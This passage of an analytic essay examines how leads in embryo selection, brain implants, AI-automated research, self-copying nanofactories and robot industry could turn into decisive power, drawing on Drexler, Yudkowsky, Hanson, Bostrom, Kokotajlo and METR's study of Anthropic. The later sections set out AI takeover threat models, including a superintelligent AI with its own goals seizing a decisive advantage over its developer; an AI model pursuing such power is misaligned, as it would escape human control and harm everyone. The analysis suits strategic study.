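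The long cycle gives rivals time to catch up only if they act before they see results. A country that waited to see what the first selected children achieved would be a generation behind, and spending more would not make its own children grow up faster. Shulman and Bostrom also discussed growing eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells, which would allow several generations of selection in a laboratory within a few years, though the final generation would still have to grow up. Scientists have bred mice from eggs grown from stem cells, but nobody has done this with humans.

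Vinge thought in 1993 that slow links between an adult's brain and a computer were feasible, because a brain can learn to use a connection even if the electrodes are not in exactly the right place. He estimated that 100 bits a second would greatly help people disabled by strokes. A link to the optic nerve might carry a million bits a second, but it would need an enormous number of precisely placed electrodes. Adding new high-speed pathways to the brain would be much harder still. He suggested putting the connections in place while the brain was forming, and proposed experiments on animal embryos.

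Brain implants have so far restored lost abilities instead of creating new ones. In 2023, a team at Stanford used one to turn a paralysed woman's attempts to speak into text at 62 words a minute, well below the speed of ordinary conversation. A healthy person can already talk to a computer, so a faster connection would help only if the speed of talking limited their thinking. Engineers can update an implant's software overnight, but new electrodes require surgery and years of trials.

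| Route | One round of improvement | How rivals can catch up | What a leader can keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software tools for people | Weeks to months | Buy or imitate the tool | Source code and practised users |
| Embryo selection | About 25 years | Use public research and IVF clinics | A head start in children already growing up |
| Brain implants | Years for new hardware | Develop and test a similar device | Surgical skill and data from users |
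| AI that does research | Weeks to months | Hire staff, copy methods, learn from the product | Model weights, chips and unreleased models |

Software tools and AI are both fast, but a developer can more easily keep AI to itself. Software tools are of little use without skilled people, who can leave for a competitor. An AI that does the research itself avoids that risk, although somebody could steal its weights.

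### How much of the work AI does

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its research and development its AI, Claude, carries out. The index uses a scale devised by Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises, as Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* explains. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and led or collaborated on more than 90%. It did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

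The index is self-reported, and Claude did much of the measuring. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. Outsiders can't repeat the measurement without those records.

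Even an accurate index would not measure how much faster research had become. If the tasks that Claude leads took 26% of the time at Anthropic, and Claude did them instantly, the company would work about 1.35 times as fast. Help with the remaining tasks could raise that figure, and time spent checking Claude's work would lower it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that human review of code had already become a bottleneck at the company.

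Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 AI agents at a time were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform. That begins to resemble the large community that Engelbart lacked. But copies of a few models probably produce similar ideas and mistakes, so 30,000 of them may produce fewer separate insights than 30,000 people in different firms.

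Staff surveys are even weaker evidence. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. In an earlier METR experiment, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used early-2025 AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

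*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes more direct measures, such as the share of research spending that goes on capital instead of people. Limited evidence on this comes from an OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI. The median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August, which would come to $150,000 a year over 250 working days. Much of the rise came after late July, when Willison guesses that staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, OpenAI's researchers could use it more than a month before customers could.

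### Is the feedback strong enough?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an AI that could design and develop its own successor as possible but not inevitable. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up even when the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. Fully automating AI research doesn't guarantee this, because automated researchers could also run out of easy ideas. The acceleration could also be self-sustaining without full automation if AI helped human researchers enough.

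Their main loop runs through *algorithmic efficiency*, which rises when developers find ways to train an equally capable model with less computing. Greater efficiency makes better models affordable, and those models help researchers find further savings. The loop sustains itself if

return to research × extra research effort per unit of capability × extra capability from efficiency > 1

The return to research is the long-run percentage rise in efficiency from each 1% rise in research effort. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set the return at 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and put the last term at 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. To keep the next doubling of efficiency from taking longer than the last, those 4.5 points would have to double research effort, which is roughly 15% more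 effort per point.

The best estimate Cunningham and colleagues could make of the actual figure was 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. By spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true value further below the threshold. But they also think the value is rising, since recent models have helped research far more than early ones did.

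At 9% per point, Yudkowsky's k would be a little under 0.6, which is too low for the loop to sustain itself. Each unit of progress that comes from hiring people and buying chips would still lead to almost 0.6 units more, then about 0.3, and so on, for a total of around 2.3. AI could therefore roughly double the long-run pace of progress without starting an explosion, as long as staff and computing kept growing.

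Several things could weaken the loop. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, with the rest going to experiments. If AI produces ideas faster than a company can test them, the supply of chips will limit the rate of progress. Some improvements are also limited in size, since a program that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can at most double in speed. AI might make such improvements quickly, causing a burst of growth that then stops. It might also become very good at tasks with answers that are easy to check, such as coding and mathematics, while improving slowly at everything else. However, better models also bring in more income, which buys more chips and data and could strengthen the loop.

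A newer study by METR suggests that progress has sped up. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research and published its findings on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, mostly to its use as an assistant to human researchers, but was very unsure of that share.

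METR gave a wider range of 1.3 to 3 once it allowed for doubts about the measurement. The scores come from tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic could censor confidential information and removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than usual.

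A 1.9-fold increase in pace does not show that the loop has become self-sustaining, since a k below 0.6 could produce about the same increase. Staff reports suggest a larger effect. The Indian Express reports that users of Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Diario Popular describes 12 as the upper end of what some employees reported. If research effort doubled between those two models, the loop would pass Cunningham and colleagues' threshold unless the newer model was more than about 4.5 points better. But a twelvefold gain in productivity is hard to reconcile with a 1.9-fold gain in the pace of progress. Staff may be overestimating their productivity, slower parts of the work may be limiting the benefit, or each advance may need far more effort than the last.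 METR saw no significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress, which makes the second explanation less likely.

The effect on the gap between developers is harder to judge, because METR's study covers only Anthropic. If every leading laboratory has sped up equally, a four-month lead is still four months, but it now contains nearly eight months of progress at the old pace. If only Anthropic has sped up, its lead is also getting longer, and outsiders may not see this at first, because much of the speedup came from models Anthropic hadn't released. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that evidence about automated AI research comes almost entirely from what companies choose to release, and that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect in advance or to rule out. A rival or a government that wanted to act before a lead became overwhelming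 would need figures that the leader has good commercial reasons to keep secret.

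## Leads in nanotechnology

Even a laboratory with a huge lead in AI research has to buy chips, electricity and equipment from others. Molecular nanotechnology might remove that need, because one group's machines could make everything the group used, including more machines. Much of the fear of a lead in nanotechnology comes from this self-sufficiency and from how quickly the machines could copy themselves.

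### How fast copying could go

In *Engines of Creation*, in a passage reprinted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Drexler estimated how fast an assembler could copy itself. He assumed that the assembler and everything else it needs to make a copy would contain a billion atoms, and that it would work at a million atoms per second. It would then copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, which is roughly how long bacteria take under good conditions. If only the original made copies, there would be 36 of them after ten hours. If every copy also made copies, there would be more than 68 billion, and in less than a day they would weigh a ton.

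Drexler pictured all this happening in a bottle of chemicals, which would soon run out. In general, if a factory copies itself in time T and its copies do the same, then after time t

number of factories = 2^(t ÷ T)

until feedstock, energy, heat or control limits the growth. Suppose T is one day and each factory needs a kilowatt of power. The owner has a one-gigawatt power station, enough for a million factories. One factory becomes about a million after 20 days, and growth then stops. A rival that started a week later has about 8,000 factories on that day, 1/128 of the leader's total. After another week it has caught up, provided it has a power station of its own and the leader has left it alone.

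Raising the limit makes little difference, since a thousand times as much power would extend growth by only ten days. Faults matter more. If half of all new factories didn't work, the number of working factories would grow by 50% a day instead of doubling, and reaching a million would take 34 days. The owner would also have to find the broken machines and clear them away.

### Drexler's worry about who comes first

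Drexler thought that the first state to build assemblers could create a decisive military force at unprecedented speed. It could test a few weapons and then make them by the ton. He also worried about what such a state might do to its own people. Rulers have usually had a reason to keep most of their subjects alive because they needed workers and soldiers, but a state with assemblers and advanced AI might not need either.

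He did not think a ban would solve the problem, since some country would probably carry on in secret. He wanted cooperating democracies to stay ahead, do the dangerous early work in sealed laboratories, and build defences before anyone needed them. That plan depends on the leading countries remaining democratic and cooperative once they have the technology, and everyone else would have to trust them.

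In a 1999 message to the Extropians list, Yudkowsky said he thought a sudden takeover would need at least a small country or a very large laboratory, and more likely a large country. He thought a small laboratory could manage it only if AI could already do part of the design work. But he also thought that if a small laboratory made the breakthrough, more than one large power might get hold of the technology, which would be a different problem.

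### Total Nano Domination

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in his November 2008 essay "Total Nano Domination", reprinted in his book with Hanson. He first asked why no company or country had compounded an early lead in computing until it ruled the world, even though engineers use computers to design better computers. He then asked whether nanotechnology would follow the same smooth course or let a small group get ahead of everyone else.

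Yudkowsky was concerned because a group with a molecular factory might not need outside suppliers, whereas Engelbart would have depended on a chipmaker and an electricity company. Atoms of the same kind are interchangeable, so Yudkowsky described the environment as full of "perfectly machined spare parts". A factory that could build solar cells could also power itself. The group could then improve every stage of its own production, and a gain at one stage would help with the others. One reader correctly objected that you can't bond just any atom to any other and get something useful. A factory in a field of mud would therefore have to sort and process its materials before it could build much.

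Yudkowsky then argued against his own worry. Suppose a hundred groups are working on self-copying machines and one succeeds a week before the rest. Robert Freitas had calculated that some replicators could spread across the Earth in two days, but to govern the Earth, the group would also need weapons or means of surveillance. Unless finished designs for these were already available, somebody would have to produce them, and a week might be far too short for that.

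The breakthrough might also be gradual. A machine might make 25% of its own parts, then 50%, 90% and 99%, while its owner still had to buy one expensive computer chip for each copy. By the time one country's machines could copy themselves from raw materials, other countries' machines might already be copying themselves from purified chemicals. Everyone would still have nuclear missiles, which would deter attacks with crude nanotechnology.

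Yudkowsky thought such a gradual course was possible mainly because the engineering would be difficult. Drexler had assumed in his 1992 technical book, *Nanosystems*, that a failed component would fail visibly, immediately and without side effects. Yudkowsky found this much less cautious than Drexler's other assumptions. He noted that programmers control every bit in a computer, yet it still takes millions of programmers to make the bits do what people want.

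### A lead of one day, or of fifty minutes

Yudkowsky next imagined a world in which many countries already have mature nanotechnology, trade designs with one another, and are racing to produce *uploads*, working copies of human minds that run on computers. One team succeeds a day before the others. Its uploads have some faults but are sane enough to do research, including research on fixing themselves.

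Nanotechnology has already made computers extremely fast, so the uploads think at 10,000 times human speed. In the first hour they do more than a year's thinking, fix some of their faults and reach 100,000 times human speed. In the second hour they do about 11 years' thinking and reach a million times human speed. If they stayed at that speed for the remaining 22 hours of the lead, they would have about 2,500 more years to think before the second team's uploads started work.

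Hanson asked whether the scenario required factories that could double in much less than a day. Yudkowsky answered that it needed little production. He guessed that about a cubic metre of molecular computers and a megawatt of electricity would be enough. In the scenario, the leading group wins because it already has very fast computers when the first good uploads arrive. If uploading came before nanotechnology and the first uploads ran at a hundredth of human speed, a one-day lead would give them 14 minutes of thinking, too little to be useful.

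In the second scenario, several countries have uploads running at 10,000 times human speed. One country discovers a way to make its uploads think 50% faster, and its rivals get the same improvement fifty minutes later. Fifty minutes is nearly a year at that speed, so the faster uploads do about half a year of extra work and use it to find two more improvements of the same size. By the time the rivals have the first improvement, the leader is 2.25 times as fast as they are.

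Countries could avoid this by sharing every discovery at once. But each would have to trust that its partners weren't withholding a trick that made uploads ten times as fast. Yudkowsky compared this world with ours, where news of a 50% better battery usually leads to nothing because somebody has to build a new factory first. If every army could rebuild its weapons within minutes, the same news could start an international crisis.

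He didn't offer either scenario as a forecast. He expected somebody to use such computers to make a dangerous AI by brute force long before things got that far. He claimed that races become less stable as the competitors take over more of their own supply chains and research, even if they all start out even. He allowed that such a world might still be stable, since the Victorians would probably be surprised that we have survived our own missiles.

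Both scenarios also assume that research consists mostly of thinking. A reader asked whether fast uploads would get results sooner from the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. To researchers running at 10,000 times human speed, a one-hour experiment would seem to take more than a year. This matters less in the subject Yudkowsky chose, because an upload can test many changes to itself by running them. In research on new weapons or materials, waiting for experiments could use up most of a one-day lead.

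### Hanson's answer

Hanson replied by reprinting parts of an older essay, *Dreams of Autarky* (Hanson, 1999), in which he argued that people who think about the future expect too much autarky, the ability to produce without buying from outsiders. Our ancestors lived in small tribes that made nearly everything for themselves, and he suspected that we still picture the future that way. Modern wealth, however, comes from people specialising and trading across the world. When regions were isolated from one another, the smaller ones grew more slowly.

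Hanson used the name "genie nanotech" for a refrigerator-sized factory that makes almost anything from a design and a few chemicals. Manufacturing was then about 15% of the American economy, and the machines and buildings used for it about 5%. Control over atoms would likely make only that 5% cheap. To make the rest of manufacturing cheap, a single device would also have to work out how to build each product, check its quality, deal with waste and recover from errors. He thought this would take far better AI than anyone had.

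These percentages may understate what cheap machinery could do. People buy much more of something when its price collapses, and a state could divert cheap production to weapons even if manufacturing were a small part of its economy. But the percentages show that controlling atoms precisely and building a factory that needs no workers are separate achievements.

Hanson had made a related point on the Extropians list in 1996. Dan Clemmensen had claimed that nanotechnology would make almost anything cheaper to produce locally than to ship, so anyone who wanted to could drop out of the world economy. Hanson answered that physical production is only one of a firm's costs, since someone also has to invent each product, prepare the equipment to make it and find customers.

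After the 2008 essay, Yudkowsky agreed that automation would probably increase by degrees, as it had in DNA sequencing. People would supervise larger and larger systems, and some of those systems would eventually run without them. Hanson replied that a fully automated factory could still import its parts. Each group might automate a different stage and ship the results to the others, an issue he had discussed in *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios*. Yudkowsky pointed to computing, where sending data costs almost nothing but most machines do hard calculations themselves instead of sending them to distant specialists. That example is weaker now, because people who use AI send their questions to remote data centres full of specialised chips.

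In a later chapter of Hanson and Yudkowsky's book, Hanson gave reasons production might stay centralised. The capacity of tanks and pipes grows with their volume, while their cost grows roughly with their surface area. A plant with a thousand times the capacity therefore costs only about a hundred times as much, which cuts the cost per unit to a tenth. Producers may also prefer to sell parts rather than recipes, because a customer who buys a recipe can pass it on. Small local plants, however, save on transport and can offer more variety. Together, these factors could favour either central or local production, and Hanson complained that nanotechnology enthusiasts usually considered only one or two of them.

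Self-sufficiency would be especially disadvantageous in a race between factories that copy themselves. Suppose a group that makes everything for itself takes two days to double its factories, while groups that trade take one. After 20 days, the isolated group has about 1,000 factories for each one it started with, and the others have about a million. A leader would gain from isolation only if its technology were so far ahead that trade added little, or if keeping its secrets mattered more than growing quickly.

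### Machines that work only in the right conditions

Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay thought it more than 90% likely that the first fully self-copying device would work only in carefully controlled conditions. It might need a precise temperature, humidity and mixture of chemicals, so it couldn't copy itself in a rainforest or on the Moon. Copying might also be slow, for example because the device received energy slowly.

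Drexler first described devices rather like bacteria, which could move about and eat many kinds of material, but he later preferred enclosed factories. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* proposes one. The factory would combine modules of several thousand tiny fabricators each and join their small products into larger ones. The paper includes calculations of how the factory could build another like itself.

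An enclosed factory could not take over the world by spreading across it. Its owner would need purified chemicals, and a government could stop the shipments. But simple chemicals are much easier to make than computer chips, and a country with a chemical industry could supply its own factories. The need for chemicals is therefore a good reason to doubt the two-day conquest of the Earth, but it does much less to rule out a large state building up its strength within its own borders.

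### Where the disagreement lies

Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected automation to advance gradually, and neither thought that copying machines alone would let a small group rule the world. Yudkowsky wrote that if someone received a molecular factory and a library of designs from the future and still failed to take over, it would be because they couldn't develop and use new products fast enough. Hanson thought the factory itself would require advanced AI.

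They disagreed over whether one group could do nearly all of the world's design work. If it could, copying would quickly turn its designs into large numbers of machines, and other people would have little to offer it. If it could not, a week's lead would give it a week's supply of things people already knew how to make. So a dangerous lead in nanotechnology probably requires an earlier lead in intelligence amplification or AI, although a modest military advance might be enough if copying were very fast and rivals had no defence.

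Yudkowsky told Hanson that with nanotechnology, one party would probably pull ahead and dominate if nobody shared, but probably not if most did. He expected AI to be worse, because a single discovery might let one party dominate even after years of sharing. Hanson saw no good argument yet for treating either technology so differently from earlier ones.

### Can anyone build it?

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, became the best-known critic of assemblers. In 2001 he argued that a machine would have to control every atom around the site of a reaction, and that there was no room for so many "fingers". He also argued that the atoms would stick to the fingers instead of moving into place. Drexler answered that his design had no such fingers, because a machine would hold one reactive molecule and press it against a chosen place, where it would react through ordinary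 chemistry.

Drexler and Smalley debated this in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003. Drexler cited enzymes and ribosomes, the parts of a cell that build proteins, as evidence that molecular machines can guide reactions. Smalley replied that these work in water, where nobody could make steel or a silicon crystal, and asked what kind of chemistry would replace them. He overstated the need for water, since chemists had already shown that some enzymes work in other liquids with only a trace of it, but his question was fair. Drexler could cite calculations for reactions in a vacuum, but neither man had an experiment that settled whether a whole factory could work that way.

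Another critic, the physicist Richard Jones, argued that random motion and sticky surfaces make tiny rigid machines much harder to build than they look in drawings, and that living cells succeed with soft parts that make use of both. In 2004, Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering reported finding no evidence in the scientific literature that self-copying machines of this kind were possible. Drexler told Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, that such criticisms were based on misunderstandings. He called building things literally "atom by atom" an inaccurate popular version of his idea, which he now prefers to call *atomically precise manufacturing*.

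*A Matter of Size*, a 2006 report by a committee of the US National Academies, did not refute the proposal. It accepted that researchers could calculate how such systems might perform in theory, but concluded that nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speeds or energy efficiency they would achieve in practice, or which line of research would lead to them. It recommended funding research that produced experimental demonstrations.

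Researchers have since made progress on parts of the problem. In 2022 the Texas company Zyvex Labs began selling a machine that removes chosen hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface, drawing lines less than a nanometre (a billionth of a metre) wide. In 2025 an Australian company, Silicon Quantum Computing, described a small quantum processor it had made by using a similar method to put phosphorus atoms into silicon. Both methods pattern a surface, one small area at a time. A microscope placing one atom every second would take 32 years to place a billion, the number in Drexler's replicator.

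Biological materials offer another route, which Drexler proposed in 1981. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins, and AI has made this work much faster. In 2023, a team at New York University described tiny DNA robots that can assemble copies of themselves. The researchers have to supply ready-made pieces of DNA and take the mixture through cycles of temperature and ultraviolet light, so these robots fit the prediction that early self-copying devices would work only in controlled conditions. The robots cannot make the pieces, let alone a computer or a solar cell. No laboratory has announced a molecular factory that can build a copy of itself from simple chemicals, and there is no good basis for predicting when one might be built.

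### Nanotechnology and strategic stability

Some writers on security have worried more that a close race might cause a war than that one leader would triumph. The physicist Mark Gubrud argued this at a nanotechnology conference in 1997. He expected countries to trade less once each could make what it needed from local materials, which would remove one of their reasons for keeping the peace. A rapid series of new weapons could also make older ones vulnerable, including the nuclear forces that now deter attack. Governments would have less time to react and less confidence that they could strike back. He thought large-scale war was likely before the technology stabilized, unless countries accepted unusually strict inspection and restraint.

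*War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, an essay published by the technology think tank IEET, makes a similar case. Nuclear weapons take a huge research and industrial effort, which limits how many countries can build them and makes the work hard to hide. Countries with molecular factories could design, test and stockpile weapons cheaply, so the author doubts they would settle into a balance like the Cold War's.

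Rapid copying also makes it harder to know how strong a rival is. Suppose two countries have equal arsenals and factories that double in number every week. If one starts to arm secretly just after a monthly inspection, it can have 16 times as many factories by the next one. The other country would therefore learn very little from counting existing weapons. It would have to watch the factories continuously, or keep a force that could survive whatever those factories might produce.

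Countries could start keeping nanotechnology research secret well before anyone built a weapon. In a scenario from Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects*, they do so at first to protect their industries. The research is then taken over by military planners, who have to prepare for what other countries could do, whether or not those countries intend to do it. The technology arrives as weapons for a surprise attack instead of as medicine or a source of wealth.

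Hanson warned that this kind of thinking can bring about the outcome people fear. In Hanson and Yudkowsky's book, he defined a "total tech war" as a race in which each side believes the other wants complete victory and so refuses to share or trade. Once a substantial group believes this, others may have to act as if it were true. He also noted that governments have wasted a lot of money on technological races because they overestimated the benefits of coming first. Yudkowsky thought the danger came from the technology itself, not from a mistaken description of it. Gubrud's argument requires only part of each view, since a country might attack because it wrongly believed its rival was about to become unbeatable.

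The German physicist Jürgen Altmann paid more attention to weapons that don't require self-copying factories. In *Military Nanotechnology* (2006), he judged possible uses by whether they would weaken arms control, make war more likely or endanger people in peacetime. He proposed limiting several of these uses, including very small armed robots and missiles, before armies came to depend on them. His approach would let inspectors start with machines that engineers know how to build, but it would not by itself prepare them for factories that double every week.

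### The industrial explosion

Something like Drexler's growth might begin with much larger machines. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought describe a process in which robots and factories build more robots and factories. At first, AI would direct human workers, which they think could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers. They estimate that with today's physical technology and AI that could do all the thinking, the whole system could copy itself about once a year, and faster as the robots improved. In the last stage, nanotechnology might cut the doubling time to days or weeks. They base this estimate on how production costs have fallen with experience and on how fast living things reproduce, so it is much less certain than the first.

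A year is close to an older estimate. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* suggests that a typical modern industrial park or machine shop could copy itself in somewhere between a few months and a year. A millionfold expansion takes about 20 doublings, so it would need roughly 2 to 20 years. With Drexler's 1,000-second replicators it would take five and a half hours. (The book gives two and a half days, which is about ten times too long for its own figures.)

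Freitas and Merkle thought that no sensible investor would pay for the slow version, because skilled people would have to operate the machines for years before there was anything to sell, and by then the factory might be out of date. Hadshar and Davidson's version avoids part of this problem, because AI would replace the skilled people and the factories could sell some of what they made. If the factories sold half their output and used the rest to expand, they would grow by 50% in each cycle, and doubling would take about 1.7 cycles instead of one.

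A robot economy could also provide some of the self-sufficiency that Hanson doubted, but only to a party that controlled a great deal of industry. Such an economy would still need mines, chemical works and chip factories, which are now spread over many countries. This favours large states and alliances over a single laboratory.

A lead in robot factories would be easier for others to survive than a lead in mature nanotechnology. If robot factories double once a year, a six-month lead makes the leader about 1.4 times as large as the follower. If nanofactories double every week, and no resource runs out, the same lead makes the leader 67 million times as large. Robot factories also take up land and need new power stations, which satellites can photograph. Rivals would probably have months or years to copy the factories, bargain or form an alliance. With a week's warning of a working nanofactory,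 they might only have time to decide whether to attack it.

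## When a lead becomes power over others

Attacking a rival's nanofactory would make sense only if the factory were about to give the rival power over the attacker. Most technological leads don't give the leader that kind of power. An animation studio with a thirty-year lead could drive the other studios out of business, but it couldn't make anyone obey it.

A lead gives a developer power over other people only if it is in something that can coerce them, such as weapons, or that can cut them off from something they need, such as food or electricity. The developer must gain the lead before rivals can respond, and the rivals must be unable either to deter it with the threat of retaliation or to unite against it. The developer's own side must also stay loyal, because officers who refuse an order can undo any advantage in weapons.

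Suppose a country invents a defence that would stop every missile, and its rivals need three years to copy it or get round it. If the defence takes four years to build, the lead runs out before the country can use it. If it takes one year, the rivals' missiles are useless against the country for two years. Even then, the rivals may have other ways to hurt it or may jointly cut off its trade, and its own army may not want to exploit the advantage.

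### Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom introduced the idea of a decisive strategic advantage in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The superiority this requires depends on the period. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a technology that would have conquered the world of the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also require safety from present and future attacks, as well as the power to destroy. A state that could wipe out its rivals but would perish in the retaliation would not have a decisive strategic advantage.

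Bostrom's argument starts from the speed of the *takeoff*, the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far more capable than any human. If takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before a second one starts. If it lasts decades, many projects will probably go through it together, with none far enough ahead to overwhelm the rest.

In between, a lead of a few months could be decisive. Bostrom imagines a takeoff lasting a year. People do most of the work of improving the AI for the first nine months, then the AI takes over most of it and progress becomes explosive. A project with a six-month head start finishes while its nearest rival is still three months short of the turning point. For the next six months, only the leader has a superintelligence, and Bostrom thinks it could use that time to disable the other projects for good. This assumes that the superintelligence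 could give the leader coercive power within six months. If it needed new factories that took two years to build, the second project would finish long before they opened.

Those behind may not be able to catch up by copying the leader, either. Bostrom compares them to racing cyclists, who lose the shelter of the riders in front if they fall too far back. A laboratory far behind may no longer understand what it is trying to copy. A project run mostly by AI might also leak less information, since it would have no disgruntled employees for a rival to hire or bribe.

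A human group with a decisive advantage might choose not to use it. A state will not normally risk all its territory for a one-in-ten chance of making it ten times larger, and people also hold back because of moral rules, uncertainty, and the harm and expense of acting. Bostrom expected harm and expense to be less of a deterrent as a group's superiority grew. A government that could disarm every other country easily and without killing anyone would be more tempted than one that had to fight a nuclear war. A superintelligent AI with its own goals might lack all these inhibitions. In that case the AI would hold the advantage, and its developer would be in its power like everyone else.

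### Can gradual progress produce one?

Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a single project could come to dominate even without Bostrom's fast takeoff. Many people who found a fast takeoff implausible had concluded that no project could. Kokotajlo accepted, for the sake of argument, AI researcher Paul Christiano's view that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. On that assumption, he still put the chance that one project or AI could gain a decisive advantage at 30% or more.

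Kokotajlo's argument uses the Elo ratings of chess, in which a player rated 400 points above another wins about 90% of the time. He guessed that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest state would have rated at least 400 points above the entire world of thirty years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If a thirty-year lead was once enough for such an advantage, then a lead of three years should be enough if progress becomes 10 times faster, and about four months if it becomes 100 times faster.

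He argued that a project could build such a lead without inventing faster than the rest of the world combined, because it would use everyone's published discoveries while keeping its own secret. Investors or a government could support it for a few years while it sold little. He also argued, as he later did to Davidson, that spying and leaks would not speed up as much as research.

Christiano replied in the discussion that a project which refused to sell its technology would have less money than its competitors and would fall behind them. In an economy growing that fast, investors who could afford the leading project one year might be relatively poor a few years later. The researcher Wei Dai suggested avoiding this problem by selling the use of an AI without revealing how it worked. Kokotajlo added that a government could tax the whole booming economy and spend the money on a secret project.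 Another reader noted that the historical comparison was between countries, and a country thirty years ahead of the world is very different from a country with one company thirty years ahead.

Christiano agreed that a major power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, and that pulling ahead would take less time as progress accelerated. He rejected the idea that a company could gain such a lead.

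Kokotajlo then found a mistake that his critics had missed, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead in time with a lead in ideas. Suppose the world used to produce 100 important ideas a year, so that a thirty-year lead amounted to 3,000 ideas. At ten times the pace, 3,000 ideas is only a three-year lead, but a project still has to find all 3,000 and keep them secret. A project that makes a tenth of the world's discoveries would hoard 100 a year and need thirty years to build that lead. With 30% of the discoveries, it would need ten years, or one year if the world moved at a hundred times the old pace.

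A general acceleration therefore shortens both the lead a project needs and the lead it has. Kokotajlo concluded that the more widely progress is spread, the less likely it is to produce a decisive advantage, which he called close to the opposite of his original conclusion. He still thought that one company doing 30% of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to produce such an advantage. The arithmetic above supports this only near the fast end of Christiano's range, unless the hoarded ideas also speed up the company's own research.

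### Military superiority

Force is the most direct way to turn a lead into power. In a paper on national strategy for superintelligence, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish *subnuclear dominance*, superiority in everything short of nuclear war, from a *strategic monopoly* on power. A leader with subnuclear dominance could probably impose its will on most of the roughly 180 countries without nuclear weapons, except those protected by an ally, but it would still have to be careful with the nine countries that have them.

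To gain a strategic monopoly, the leader would have to make those nuclear weapons useless and be confident that it had. If a rival launched a thousand warheads, a defence that stopped 99% of them would let ten through. The leader can't test the whole system against a real attack, so it can't be sure the defence would work, even if a brilliant AI designed it. Rivals can also add or hide weapons while the leader is still building its defence.

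Size is another obstacle, especially for a company. In a 2014 discussion of Bostrom's book, Christiano pointed out that a project with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. A thousandfold gain would give it the equivalent of a trillion-dollar budget, less than half of what the world now spends on its armed forces each year. A weapon that made existing forces irrelevant would change this comparison, but a company building one would have to hide it from its own government.

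### Control of what others need

A leader can also threaten to withhold its technology. If hospitals, banks and power grids came to depend on one developer's AI, the developer could demand a great deal to keep it running. The next best alternative would limit this power. Open models currently trail the best closed ones by roughly half a year, so customers who lost access could switch to a slightly weaker model. That would be an inconvenience now. But if half a year came to mean a hundredfold difference in ability, businesses with only the weaker model might be unable to compete, and countries might be unable to defend themselves.

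The history of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and motors, shows how threats of this kind work and how they weaken. China mined nearly all of them in 2010, when it cut exports and prices soared. Other countries opened mines, and China's share of mining fell to about 60% over the following decade. But China kept most of the refining. When it restricted exports again in 2025, some foreign car factories had to stop production within two months, even though other governments had had fifteen years' warning. China gained concessions rather than obedience, because those governments controlled things it wanted.

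A supplier loses much of this power if its customers have stockpiles or a second source, or if it needs their money as much as they need its product. A desperate government may also seize the supplier's data centres, but this fails if the machines are abroad or useless without the developer's help.

### Buying up assets

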